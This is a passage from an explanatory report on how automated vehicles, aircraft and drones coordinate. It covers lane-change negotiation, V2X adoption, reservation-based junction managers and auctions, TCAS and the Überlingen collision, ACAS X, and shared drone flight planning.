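The success rate rose mainly because cars made fewer attempts that were bound to fail. Completed lane changes rose by only 7% in lighter traffic and 22% in denser traffic. Real plans would be less reliable than the simulated ones, because the simulation calculated the neighbours' paths with the same models that moved them.

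Cancellation halved the average time that cars spent on failed attempts. At medium and high traffic densities, cars started 20–30% more attempts, but at most of these densities they completed only 5–7% more lane changes, because many of the extra attempts were also cancelled. In a third set of simulations, from *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), A could ask a car farther back if the nearest one could not make room. The second car back was the partner in 20–30% of negotiations, and cars beyond it almost never were.

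Deng and colleagues simulated a crossing between a car creeping out of a side road and a car approaching on the main road from 110 metres away. Without communication, the two cars took 11.7 seconds to clear the junction. With negotiation, they took 6.4 seconds if it began after 1.3 seconds and 9.1 if it began after 3, so the later start roughly halved the time saved. But the baseline was very cautious. With the accelerations the study allowed, a bolder driver in the side-road car could have gone first without any negotiation, clearing the junction in about 4.2 seconds, while the other car needed at least 4.5 seconds to reach it.

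### Why 30% of cars make only 9% of pairs

Negotiation, like radio-linked following, works only if both cars have compatible equipment. If a share *p* of cars is equipped and cars meet at random, both cars in a pair are equipped with probability *p*². If 30% of cars are equipped, both cars are equipped in 9% of pairs.

| Share of cars equipped | Pairs in which both are equipped | Groups of four in which all are equipped | Pairs in which at least one is equipped |
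|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 51% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 91% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 99% |

Early buyers gain the least. Raising the share of equipped vehicles from 10% to 20% adds 3 percentage points to the share of pairs that can communicate, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 17. Incompatible radios reduce the number of pairs further. If 30% of vehicles were equipped but split evenly between two incompatible standards, only 4.5% of pairs could communicate. Robotaxi fleets can do better than the table shows in districts where they are concentrated, if rival companies use the same messages.

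Roadside equipment reduces the problem because an equipped car can benefit from it even when the cars around it are unequipped. At 30% adoption, 30% of cars can receive signal timings, while only 9% of pairs can negotiate. If the roadside equipment also has cameras or lidar, it can detect unequipped cars and warn equipped ones about them. At least one car in 51% of pairs could then receive a warning about the other. Unequipped cars still receive no messages and cannot negotiate.

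### Partly cooperative traffic in simulation

Mertens and Buchholz (2025), in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, tested a system of this kind. Roadside sensors track every car in an area about 100 metres across, and a nearby server works out in which order the equipped cars should pass. It gives each one an earliest time to enter the shared space, a latest time to leave it, or both. Any car can refuse, in which case the server cancels the plan for everyone and starts again. The server assumes that each unequipped car will take whichever route causes the most conflict. (The next section covers systems that give every car a reservation.)

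The researchers ran 316 scenarios based on real junctions, roundabouts and a narrow stretch of road. They compared the full method with equipped cars that received no help, and with equipped cars that the server told only which other equipped cars would not cross their path.

| Measure | 40% of cars equipped | 100% equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait without coordination | 4.6 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
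| Change in wait from route information alone | −7% | −23% |
| Change in wait from full coordination | −13% | −65% |
| Change in vehicles per hour from full coordination | +3% | +19% |

At 40% adoption, both vehicles are equipped in only 16% of random pairs, so the gain is small. More than half of the reduction in waiting came from route information, which is much simpler than changing who goes first. Near misses did not become more common. However, each simulation had at most ten vehicles and no cyclists, and the researchers excluded about 1% of runs because of software crashes or timeouts.

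### CoSel: using messages to choose between plans

Messages may be useful only rarely, which makes it hard to train a driving system to respond to them. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, November 2026) examined 7,158 cases in which the expert driver braked in response to an event in a cooperative training dataset. The car's own sensors could detect the cause in 97.7% of cases, and in no case was the cause a road user ahead that only the roadside equipment had detected.

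Li and colleagues therefore kept messages out of the planner, which uses only the car's own cameras to propose many possible paths and speeds. A separate program combines the car's detections with those from roadside equipment and other cars, predicts how everyone will move, and estimates the risk of each proposal. If the planner's first choice is too risky, the system takes the closest alternative that is safe enough. When no messages arrive, it runs the same test using only the car's own detections.

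The comparison covered 85 routes in the CARLA simulator, with one roadside unit. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| System | Information | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| CoSel's planner alone | Own sensors | 57.6 |
| CoSel without roadside data | Own sensors | 62.9 |
| TCP, an earlier system | Own sensors | 66.7 |
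| CoDriving, its best version | Own sensors and roadside data | 63.2 |
| CoSel | Own sensors and roadside data | 70.7 |

Roadside data raised CoSel's score by 7.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 15.5, so the benefit could be very small. TCP, which received no messages, beat every earlier cooperative system in the comparison. However, it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 of the 85 routes, compared with 18 for CoSel.

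The case for messages is stronger when the car's own sensors fail. Li and colleagues staged 72 dangerous scenarios, then repeated them with every pedestrian erased from the car's camera and lidar data. CoSel's collisions rose only from 17 to 19, while the standard CoDriving system's rose from 19 to 32. Without the roadside data, CoSel had 51 collisions. The tests assumed that messages always arrived on time, the assumption most likely to fail on a street.

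### Cars that negotiate in words

*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets cars negotiate in ordinary language instead of fixed message formats. When the software predicts a conflict, a small language model in each affected car states what that car will do and what it requests from the others. An evaluator scores the result for safety, progress and agreement, and the cars revise their plans over several rounds. Faster software continues to drive the cars during the negotiation.

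In simulated scenarios where two to eight cars had conflicting routes, CoLMDriver succeeded in 80%, compared with 72% for a version that followed traffic rules. When the researchers removed the step that limits each negotiation to cars likely to conflict, the cars kept stopping and the success rate fell to zero, below the 13% they achieved without negotiating.

Later results suggest that language adds little to rules. MDrive, a 2026 benchmark, tested both versions on 225 scenarios. Li and colleagues list the MDrive results beside their own.

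| System | Success in Liu and colleagues' tests | Average success on MDrive |
|---|---|---|
| CoDriving, no language | 57% | 73% |
| Rule-based version of CoLMDriver | 72% | 67% |
| CoLMDriver | 80% | 68% |

CoSel's planner, using only its own sensors, succeeded in 72% of cases on MDrive. With messages it reached 78%.

*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent negotiations in which each car keeps telling the other to yield. Its cars consider several plans at once and take the best one after at most three rounds. Overall success rose from 80% to 81%, and from 63% to 67% with pedestrians and cyclists present. Success in lane changes rose from 50% to 63%, but that difference is probably a single success, since all the lane-change rates are multiples of one eighth, which suggests eight tests.

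### Deployment and the case for onboard sensors

Public authorities have supported V2X for years without settling on one approach. In the United States, NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require new cars to have radios for exchanging messages, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission, which allocates radio frequencies, gave more than half of the band reserved for road safety to other uses, and in its November 2024 rules it chose a cellular-based technology for the rest. In its 2024 plan, the Department of Transportation aimed to have V2X on 20% of the National Highway System by 2028 and on all of it by 2036.

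In Europe, Volkswagen has built a Wi-Fi-based system into the Golf since 2019. That year, EU governments rejected a European Commission rule that would have favoured this technology over a cellular alternative. China chose the cellular technology, and in July 2024 its industry ministry and four other government bodies selected 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots that link vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud servers. The pilots do not show how many cars or junctions had working equipment by late 2026.

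Standards for negotiation are newer than those for sharing status. SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) covers manoeuvre messages in the United States, while the European equivalent was still a draft in January 2025.

A carmaker has good reasons to rely on onboard sensors in the meantime. Pedestrians, older cars and fallen branches send no messages, so a car needs the same sensors to detect them whether or not it has a radio. The first cars with radios would also have few others to communicate with. SAE International explicitly avoids suggesting that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe, and TCP's score shows that a good system without messages can outperform a cooperative one.

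Better sensors still cannot see through a building or detect a plan that another car has not yet begun to carry out. In CoSel's tests, for dangers that the car's own sensors later confirmed, warnings from roadside data typically came 1.4 seconds earlier. At 50 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in that time. V2X should therefore add information to a car that can already drive safely without it.

### False messages

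A signal controller that acts on vehicle messages without verifying them can time its lights badly when those messages are false. A device that is faulty or has been tampered with could report cars that do not exist or request priority it should not have, and the controller might then give green time to an empty road while a queue grows on another.

Digital signatures are the first defence. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and a certificate from a trusted authority lets the receiver check that the message came from an approved device and that nobody altered it on the way. The certificate can also permit the device to request priority, as an ambulance's would. If a device misbehaves, the authority can revoke its certificate.

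A message with a valid signature can still be false, because an approved car may have a broken position sensor or software that someone has tampered with. Receivers therefore also need plausibility checks. A car cannot jump 200 metres between two messages or occupy the same space as another, and a reported queue should also appear on the junction's own detectors. Cars regularly change their certificates to prevent tracking, but this makes some checks harder, such as noticing that several apparent cars are really one device.

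The controller should also limit the effect of any message. If it enforces minimum green times, maximum extensions and a ban on conflicting greens regardless of what it receives, a false message can cause delay but cannot send two streams of traffic into each other.

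## A junction manager that allocates road space

In the partly cooperative system that Mertens and Buchholz simulated, any car could refuse the server's plan. A reservation-based junction is stricter because no car may enter without a reservation from the junction manager, a computer that allocates space and time inside the junction. There are no red phases, so cars from all directions can cross at once by passing through gaps in each other's streams. Dresner and Stone proposed the idea in 2004 in *Multiagent Traffic Management*, and much of the later research builds on their design.

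### How a car reserves its path

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes the full system. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and records which car holds each tile at each moment.

1. An approaching car sends a request with its arrival time and speed, its lane, the direction it will take, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
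2. The manager simulates the crossing and notes which tiles the car would occupy at each moment, with a margin for small errors.
3. If no other car holds those tiles at those times, the manager reserves them and sends a confirmation with limits on the car's acceleration.
4. If there is a conflict, the manager refuses. The car slows down and asks again.
5. A car that cannot keep its reservation cancels it. After crossing, a car can report that it has left.

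The design avoids the danger in the two generals' problem, because neither side's uncertainty can cause a crash. If a confirmation is lost, the manager keeps tiles free for a car that does not come, and the car stays out of the junction and asks again.

Early versions still produced deadlock. In one, cars had to keep a constant speed inside the junction, so a car that had slowed down while waiting held its tiles for longer. This slowed the next car, and in heavy traffic all the cars eventually stopped. The later version lets cars accelerate as they cross.

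In another form of deadlock, a car reserves tiles that the car in front of it needs, so neither can go. The manager has no data on the order of cars in a lane, but it can estimate each car's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. A car due in 6 seconds at 15 metres per second is about 90 metres away. After refusing a car, the manager rejects requests from cars farther back in the same lane until it has granted one from a nearer car.

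### Two cars and four tiles

Suppose a junction has one lane in each direction, traffic keeps right, and the manager divides the junction into four tiles. Each car occupies one tile at a time for one second. Car A, heading north, needs the south-east tile and then the north-east one. Car B, heading east, needs the south-west tile and then the south-east one. A sends its request first and gets a reservation that starts at 10 seconds. B then requests one that starts at 9 seconds.

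| Time | Car A | Car B, first request | Car B, second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 s | – | South-west | – |
| 10–11 s | South-east | South-east (taken) | South-west |
| 11–12 s | North-east | – | South-east |

The manager rejects B's first request because both cars would be in the south-east tile between 10 and 11 seconds. B slows down and requests an entry time one second later, which the manager approves. Both cars are then inside the junction together for two seconds, but never in the same tile at the same time. If the whole junction were a single tile, B would have to wait until 12 seconds to enter.

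Smaller tiles usually let the manager schedule cars closer together, but in Dresner and Stone's simulations a 3-by-3 grid caused more delay than a 2-by-2 one. With two lanes in each direction, cars travelling in opposite directions both need the middle row of the 3-by-3 grid, although their paths never cross.

### Delay compared with lights and stop signs

Dresner and Stone simulated a junction with three lanes in each of the four directions. Even in heavy traffic, reservations delayed the average car by only about 0.35 seconds. A stop sign delayed cars by about 3 seconds in light traffic and by more as traffic grew, even though the simulated cars used the stop sign more efficiently than human drivers would. In a simpler test with one lane in each direction, traffic lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds all became overloaded at a traffic level where a four-tile manager delayed cars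 by less than a tenth of a second.

These results depend on demanding assumptions: all or nearly all cars are automated and follow the protocol, the radio can handle hundreds of cars at once, and every car knows its position accurately and arrives at its reserved time. The simulated cars never skid, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The traffic lights used for comparison ran on fixed cycles, so the tests do not show how much reservations would improve on signals that respond to traffic.

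### Where first come, first served works badly

The manager grants requests in the order they arrive, which is simple but can make cars wait unnecessarily. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) describes a car whose path conflicts with the paths of several others, which do not conflict with each other. With ten cars in total, nine have to wait if that car asks first, but only one waits if it asks last.

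This can happen repeatedly where a side street meets a main road. In *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) constructed examples in which reservations gave side-street cars too much priority and increased total delay. In another example, reservations attracted drivers to a route until its queues grew without limit, a feedback much like the one between signals and route choice. Signals also did better than reservations on two networks based on real planning data. On a model of downtown Austin's grid, where the crossing streets are more alike, reservations did much better than signals.

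*Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Behavior on Arterial and Freeway Networks* reports a 78% cut in travel time on a simulated downtown network, but the simulation combined reservations with shorter gaps between cars, so the figure does not isolate the effect of reservations.

In *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles*, Levin (2017) blames much of the inefficiency on having cars request slots that the manager accepts or refuses. Levin proposes that the manager assign the slots itself. It can then look for a better crossing order, though finding the best one may take too long when cars are already approaching.

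Scheduling is harder across neighbouring junctions. If two cars meet at one junction and again at the next, their order at the first affects when they reach the second, and a plan for the second may require a different order at the first. In *Distributed Cooperative Driving in Multi-Intersection Road Networks*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021) break this circular dependency by having each junction's controller schedule only nearby cars, using information from neighbouring controllers about cars on the way. They tested the method in simulation, with every car automated and no lane changes.

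### Auctions for crossing slots

Vasirani and Ossowski replaced first-come, first-served allocation with an auction. Each car adds a bid to its request. The manager collects bids for about a second, then spends another second looking for the most valuable set of requests that don't conflict. Winners pay what they bid.

In simulation, high bidders had about 30% less delay than low bidders. Bidding more than ten times the average reduced delay little further, because cars still had to wait for the queue in front of them. In heavy traffic the average driver was worse off, because one high bid could beat several lower ones that the manager could have granted together. The manager refused up to four times as many requests as it did under first come, first served.

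Low bidders may also wait a very long time. Vasirani and Ossowski say that their manager cannot refuse a car forever, because it blocks requests from the cars behind a refused car. However, that rule applies only within a lane, so it does not block higher bids from other lanes. In *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, Carlino, Boyles and Stone (2013) warn that in a simple auction, a steady stream of richer drivers could hold up a poorer one indefinitely.

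In Carlino and colleagues' system, software bids for each passenger by dividing the remaining trip budget among the junctions ahead. Cars can also add to the bid of the car at the front of their lane. For example, if the front car bids 30 cents and the one behind adds 20, their combined 50 cents beats a rival lane's 40. The winners split a price of 40 cents in proportion to their bids, so the front car pays 24 and the second pays 16. The second car must then bid again for its own turn.

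To protect drivers with little money, the researchers added "system bids", which multiply the bids of certain cars, such as those that have waited a long time or are trying to leave a full street. They simulated 30,000 trips in each of four cities, with a mixture of stop signs, signals and reservation junctions. The table shows the average trip time in seconds.

| City | First come, first served | Equal bids | Auction | Equal bids plus system bids | Auction plus system bids |
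|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

The plain auction made trips longer in Baton Rouge, and trips in Seattle were longer with system bids than with the auction alone. In every city, one of the two versions with equal bids came within 10% of the fastest auction. Much of the benefit therefore came from responding to demand and queues, which a city could do without charging anyone. Levin and Boyles similarly found, in *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, that much of the auctions' advantage came from a random effect that gave longer queues a larger share of the junction.

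An auction's remaining advantage is that it can favour urgent trips, but a bid also reflects how much money someone has. Vasirani and Ossowski answer that richer drivers would pay more towards the roads. That helps poorer drivers only if the city spends the money in ways that benefit them. A manager can give ambulances priority without an auction. In one version of Dresner and Stone's system, the manager grants reservations only to lanes that contain an approaching emergency vehicle, so the cars in front of it clear the way.

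### When one car breaks down in the junction

Cars in a reservation junction pass so close to each other that their sensors register an ordinary crossing as an imminent collision. Dresner and Stone therefore programmed the cars to ignore other vehicles inside the junction and rely on the manager, so if a tyre bursts and causes a crash, the cars behind keep driving into the wreck.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) simulated this by stopping one car dead at a random place in a busy junction. Any car that touched a crashed car also stopped dead. The table shows the average number of crashed cars after 60 seconds, including the first.

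| Safety measures | Three lanes in each direction | Six lanes in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Manager stops granting reservations | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Manager also sends a warning, which 60% of cars receive | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Manager also sends a warning, which all cars receive | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The first measure helps most, because it keeps out cars that do not yet have a reservation. The warning goes to cars that already have one. Those that can still stop before the junction do so, and those already inside start using their sensors again and brake if they are about to hit something. Dresner and Stone considered having every car in the junction stop, but cars that could have driven clear would then block others.

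The figures assume that the manager learns of the crash immediately. With a five-second delay, about as many cars crashed as when none received the warning.

Dresner and Stone argue that the system would still be safer than today's traffic. They compare 3.2 crashed cars per incident with one in an ordinary crash, so preventing 70% of crashes would offset the larger incidents. They also cite a report that driver error causes over 95% of crashes. If automation eliminated all of those, the remaining 5%, at 3.2 cars each, would mean about 84% fewer crashed cars than today. Without the safety measures, each incident would involve 90.9 cars, and the same calculation gives about 4.5 times as many crashed cars as today.

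The argument depends on the assumption that automation removes driver error without adding failures of its own. A software fault, for example, could affect many cars at once. The simulation also tested only one kind of breakdown and left out others, such as a car that can no longer brake or steer. A safer design would always let cars brake for what they detect, but they would then need wider gaps, which would reduce the junction's capacity.

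### Junctions without a manager

A manager needs equipment at every junction, which would be hard to justify on quiet streets. VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Replacing the Stop Sign*, propose that cars at these junctions coordinate directly by radio. Within 75 metres of the junction, each car repeatedly broadcasts a claim with its lane, its turn, and the times it will enter and leave. It may enter after broadcasting the claim for at least 0.4 seconds, provided no other claim has priority.

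A car waiting at the junction has priority over one still moving. If two moving cars' claims conflict, the one that would leave earlier goes first. Between two waiting cars, priority goes to the one on the right, then to one that is not turning, and finally to the one with the lower identification number. A car that loses has to claim a later time.

With fewer than 0.2 cars arriving per second, the simulated cars had almost no delay under the radio method, compared with about 3 seconds at a four-way stop and 18 at a traffic light. The light was a weak baseline because it served the four directions one after another. If opposite directions had shared a green of the same length, the average wait would have been roughly 5 seconds. The radio method handled about 0.4 cars per second, only slightly more than the four-way stop, which failed above 0.35.

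Lost messages are more dangerous without a manager, because a car that receives no claim may conclude that the junction is free. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues recorded no collisions while fewer than 40% of messages were lost. Between 40% and 60%, collisions occurred in 5 of 1,200 half-hour simulations, and at 70% they occurred in 7 of 200. A car can also gain priority by falsely reporting that it has stopped at the junction. The researchers suggest spot checks and penalties to deter this.

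### Human drivers and pedestrians

Human drivers cannot reserve tiles, so Dresner and Stone also designed a version that keeps the traffic lights. A green light reserves all the tiles that drivers facing it might use. Automated cars can cross against a red light if they reserve a path through the remaining tiles.

This gives early buyers some benefit even if the cars around them are unequipped. But Dresner and Stone concede that with many human drivers, the system improves little on traffic lights. The large gains came when at most 5% of drivers were human and the lights gave green to one lane at a time. In light traffic, those human drivers waited longer than at an ordinary light. No city is yet close to having 95% of its cars automated.

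Pedestrians are a harder problem, because the reservation system has no moment when a whole stream of cars stops. Walking at 1.2 metres per second, a person needs about 17.5 seconds to cross six lanes of 3.5 metres each. The manager would have to keep the crossing clear for that long plus a wide margin, and longer still for some people. Regular pedestrian phases would bring back much of the waiting that reservations are meant to remove. People may also step out without pressing a button, so a car still needs its sensors to cross safely, even with a reservation.

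### Manager failures and liability

Each junction has its own manager, so one broken computer does not stop a whole city. A power cut could still disable many managers at once, just as the San Francisco blackout disabled traffic lights. Cars could fall back on the method without a manager, but long queues would be likely. That method handles only about 0.4 cars per second at a small junction, while Dresner and Stone's crash tests used 5 per second at a larger one. All the cars would also have to agree that the manager had failed, or some might follow its reservations while others followed the claims.

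Reservations would also complicate liability. Drivers at a traffic light still have to watch for other cars, whereas a reservation is closer to a promise that the path will be clear. After a collision, the blame could therefore fall on the road agency, the manager's supplier, or the developer of a car that arrived late. Message records would help investigators establish what happened, but a city would probably want the law to settle who pays for collisions before it offered reservations.

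### From simulation to streets

As of late 2026, no public junction is known to have replaced its signals with a reservation system. *LIDSA* (2026) lists recent work on negotiation between cars, formal safety guarantees and networks of junctions. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that roadside junction management has mostly been studied in simulation. Its tests used five automated model cars with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, then four automated cars and one driven by a human. Roadside sensors detected the human-driven car, and the manager resumed its normal order after that car crossed. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) still describes its system as a proof of concept.

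Closed sites are a more realistic place to start. Factories already direct automated vehicles centrally, as Vasirani and Ossowski point out. A robotaxi depot would also suit reservations, because one company controls every car, speeds are low, and the operator can keep pedestrians out.

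## How aircraft, drones and satellites coordinate

Reservation junctions are still mostly confined to simulation, but airliners from rival companies have automatically coordinated their manoeuvres to avoid collisions since the 1990s. Their collision avoidance system, TCAS, handles a problem like that of two cars meeting on an unmarked road. Two aircraft on a collision course will miss each other if one climbs while the other descends, but they may still collide if both climb.

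Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is the last resort if they fail. It works independently of equipment on the ground.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the procedure in its 2011 guide to TCAS.

1. TCAS interrogates nearby aircraft by radio, up to once a second. Each aircraft's transponder replies automatically with its altitude, and the delay before the reply arrives reveals its distance.
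2. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew of traffic at 48 seconds and issues an order at 35, if the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be.
3. To choose the order, TCAS calculates how far apart the aircraft would pass if its own pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay. It picks the direction that gives more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It then selects the mildest order that leaves enough room.
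4. TCAS sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. An aircraft that has chosen to climb sends the equivalent of "do not climb", once a second.
5. The other aircraft's TCAS has to choose the remaining direction. If both aircraft choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

Suppose two jets at the same altitude approach head-on at 450 knots each. They get a nautical mile closer every four seconds, so the crews receive a warning at about 12 nautical miles and an order at just under 9. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and climbs at the standard 1,500 feet per minute will be about 700 feet higher when the jets meet. The jets will pass 1,400 feet apart if the other pilot descends at the same rate, but will still be at the same altitude if the other pilot also climbs.

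TCAS also works when the other aircraft has only a transponder, although that aircraft cannot receive an order. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and their pilots obeyed. The first airlines to install TCAS therefore gained a lot immediately, unlike the first buyers of V2X radios.

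### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both, but only one controller was working while a colleague rested. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

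| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begin to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew respond about two seconds later |
| 33 | The copilot points out the order to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
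| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and places the Boeing on the wrong side | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, and the Boeing's crew had followed its unit's instruction. The controller's instruction could also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but the controller did not know that the Boeing's crew had received a TCAS instruction to descend.

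BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS order. It also blamed the air traffic company for tolerating a single controller on duty at night, and aviation authorities for incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS rules. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules differently.

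There had been a warning 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when two airliners with 677 people on board nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb. Late manoeuvres by both crews prevented a collision but injured 100 people, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation.

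### Which order prevails

Pilots must now follow a TCAS order when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. They may depart from the order if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall, but they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A pilot who receives a conflicting instruction replies "unable, TCAS RA" (RA means resolution advisory, the official name for a TCAS order). Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once they know its crew is following a TCAS order.

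This ranking makes sense because TCAS has up-to-date information on the maneuvers coordinated between the two aircraft, while a controller may not. But the controller usually learns of a TCAS order only when a pilot reports it, which took the Boeing's crew 23 seconds. Some countries now send TCAS orders directly to controllers' screens, although there are no international procedures for using them.

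The rule does not help if a crew disobeys, so engineers also changed the software. Version 7.0, which both aircraft at Überlingen used, could reverse an order if circumstances changed. But it could fail to do so when both aircraft were climbing or both were descending, and they stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. EUROCONTROL reports eight more cases of this in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

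When version 7.1 detects that one aircraft is not following its order, it reverses the other aircraft's order. At Überlingen, this would have meant telling the Boeing to climb while the Tupolev continued down. It waits at least 10 seconds after the first order and does not reverse in the last four seconds, when a pilot would have little time to respond. Those limits would have left 22 of the 36 seconds between the first order and the collision for a reversal.

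Engineers also replaced the spoken order "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which told pilots to climb or descend more slowly, with "level off, level off". Some pilots had misunderstood the old wording and done the opposite, including 15 times in French airspace in 2004 and 2005.

The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, but Europe did not require that version on all large aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

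### ACAS X

TCAS chooses its orders with a complex set of hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that engineers calculate in advance. For each situation *s* and possible order *a*, the table contains a value *Q*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*R* is the immediate reward, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for giving, strengthening or reversing an order. *P* is the probability that the order leads to the next situation *s*′, and the sum covers every possible next situation. The last term is the value of the best order *a*′ available in *s*′. The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. In flight, ACAS X estimates how likely each situation is, averages each order's values weighted by those probabilities, and issues the order with the highest average. Doing nothing is also an option,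 and it can be the best one while it is unclear which aircraft will end up higher.

ACAS X keeps the TCAS coordination messages, so an aircraft with the new system can coordinate with one that has the old one. If ACAS X receives "do not climb", it adds a large penalty to every order to climb. Engineers could therefore replace the whole decision method without upgrading every aircraft at once.

Drones often cannot climb fast enough to escape, so the version for larger drones, ACAS Xu, can also order turns. Turns are harder to coordinate, because sending one aircraft up and the other down always separates them, but the right combination of turns depends on how they meet. Katz and colleagues explain that two aircraft approaching head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while they should turn in opposite directions when one is overtaking the other. When their paths cross at an angle,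 the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu uses a second table to choose the message it sends.

Regulators have approved ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, but it is uncertain how many aircraft use it. The FAA stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II equipment in March 2022, according to an undated FAA presentation that also reported no certifications of ACAS Xa at that time. The European Commission (2025) changed its rules so that large aeroplanes can carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL wrote in April 2025 that it was unclear when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft as airlines update their electronics, which may reflect later progress.

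### How rival drone companies share airspace

Delivery drones from different companies can avoid most conflicts before take-off. ASTM International's F3548 standard sets out how the companies' planning services exchange flight plans.

1. The operator describes the flight as one or more blocks of airspace, each with boundaries, a floor, a ceiling, and start and end times. The blocks are larger than the drone's path to allow for wind and navigation errors.
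2. The operator's planning service asks a shared directory which other services have plans nearby, then gets the details directly from those services.
3. The service checks for overlaps. Two plans conflict only if they share the same airspace at the same time.
4. If there is no conflict, the service registers the plan. It has to include the current version codes of the other plans nearby, which proves that it has seen them.
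5. If the drone leaves its planned airspace during the flight, its service alerts the others.

For example, one drone might have a block of airspace from 10:00 to 10:04, while a second company wants the same block from 10:03 to 10:06. The second company can start a minute later, or fly above or below the first drone. Where the rules prohibit overlaps between flights of equal priority, the plan registered first keeps its place. An emergency flight can have higher priority, and the other operator then has to replan.

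The version codes also prevent two services from both registering flights in the same airspace after checking it at the same moment and finding it empty. Under F3548, the directory accepts the first plan and rejects the second, because the second service does not have the code for the plan just registered.

In July 2024, the FAA allowed Zipline and Wing, a drone company owned by Alphabet, to deliver packages in the same airspace near Dallas without observers watching the drones. The companies use shared planning to keep their drones apart. This is good evidence that competitors can exchange plans in commercial service, but the approval does not show how often their plans conflict or drones leave their planned airspace.

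A low conflict rate in a small drone service could also be misleading. With *n* drones in the air, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could conflict. Twenty drones make 190 pairs and 200 make 19,900, so ten times as many drones could produce about a hundred times as many conflicts if they fly in the same area.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules that would require this kind of planning for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal also covered approval of the companies that provide the planning services.

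Drones also need to detect and avoid other aircraft in flight, because planning cannot protect them from a helicopter whose pilot has not shared a plan. Unmanned Airspace reports that new FAA standards for detect-and-avoid equipment took effect on 26 February 2026. They cover busy urban airspace below 5,000 feet and radar that can support the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

### Satellites that move and satellites that hold still

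Satellite operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, but they cannot predict positions exactly. So they estimate the probability of a collision and move a satellite if that probability exceeds a threshold. If two operators each move their satellites without telling the other, they could create a new collision risk.

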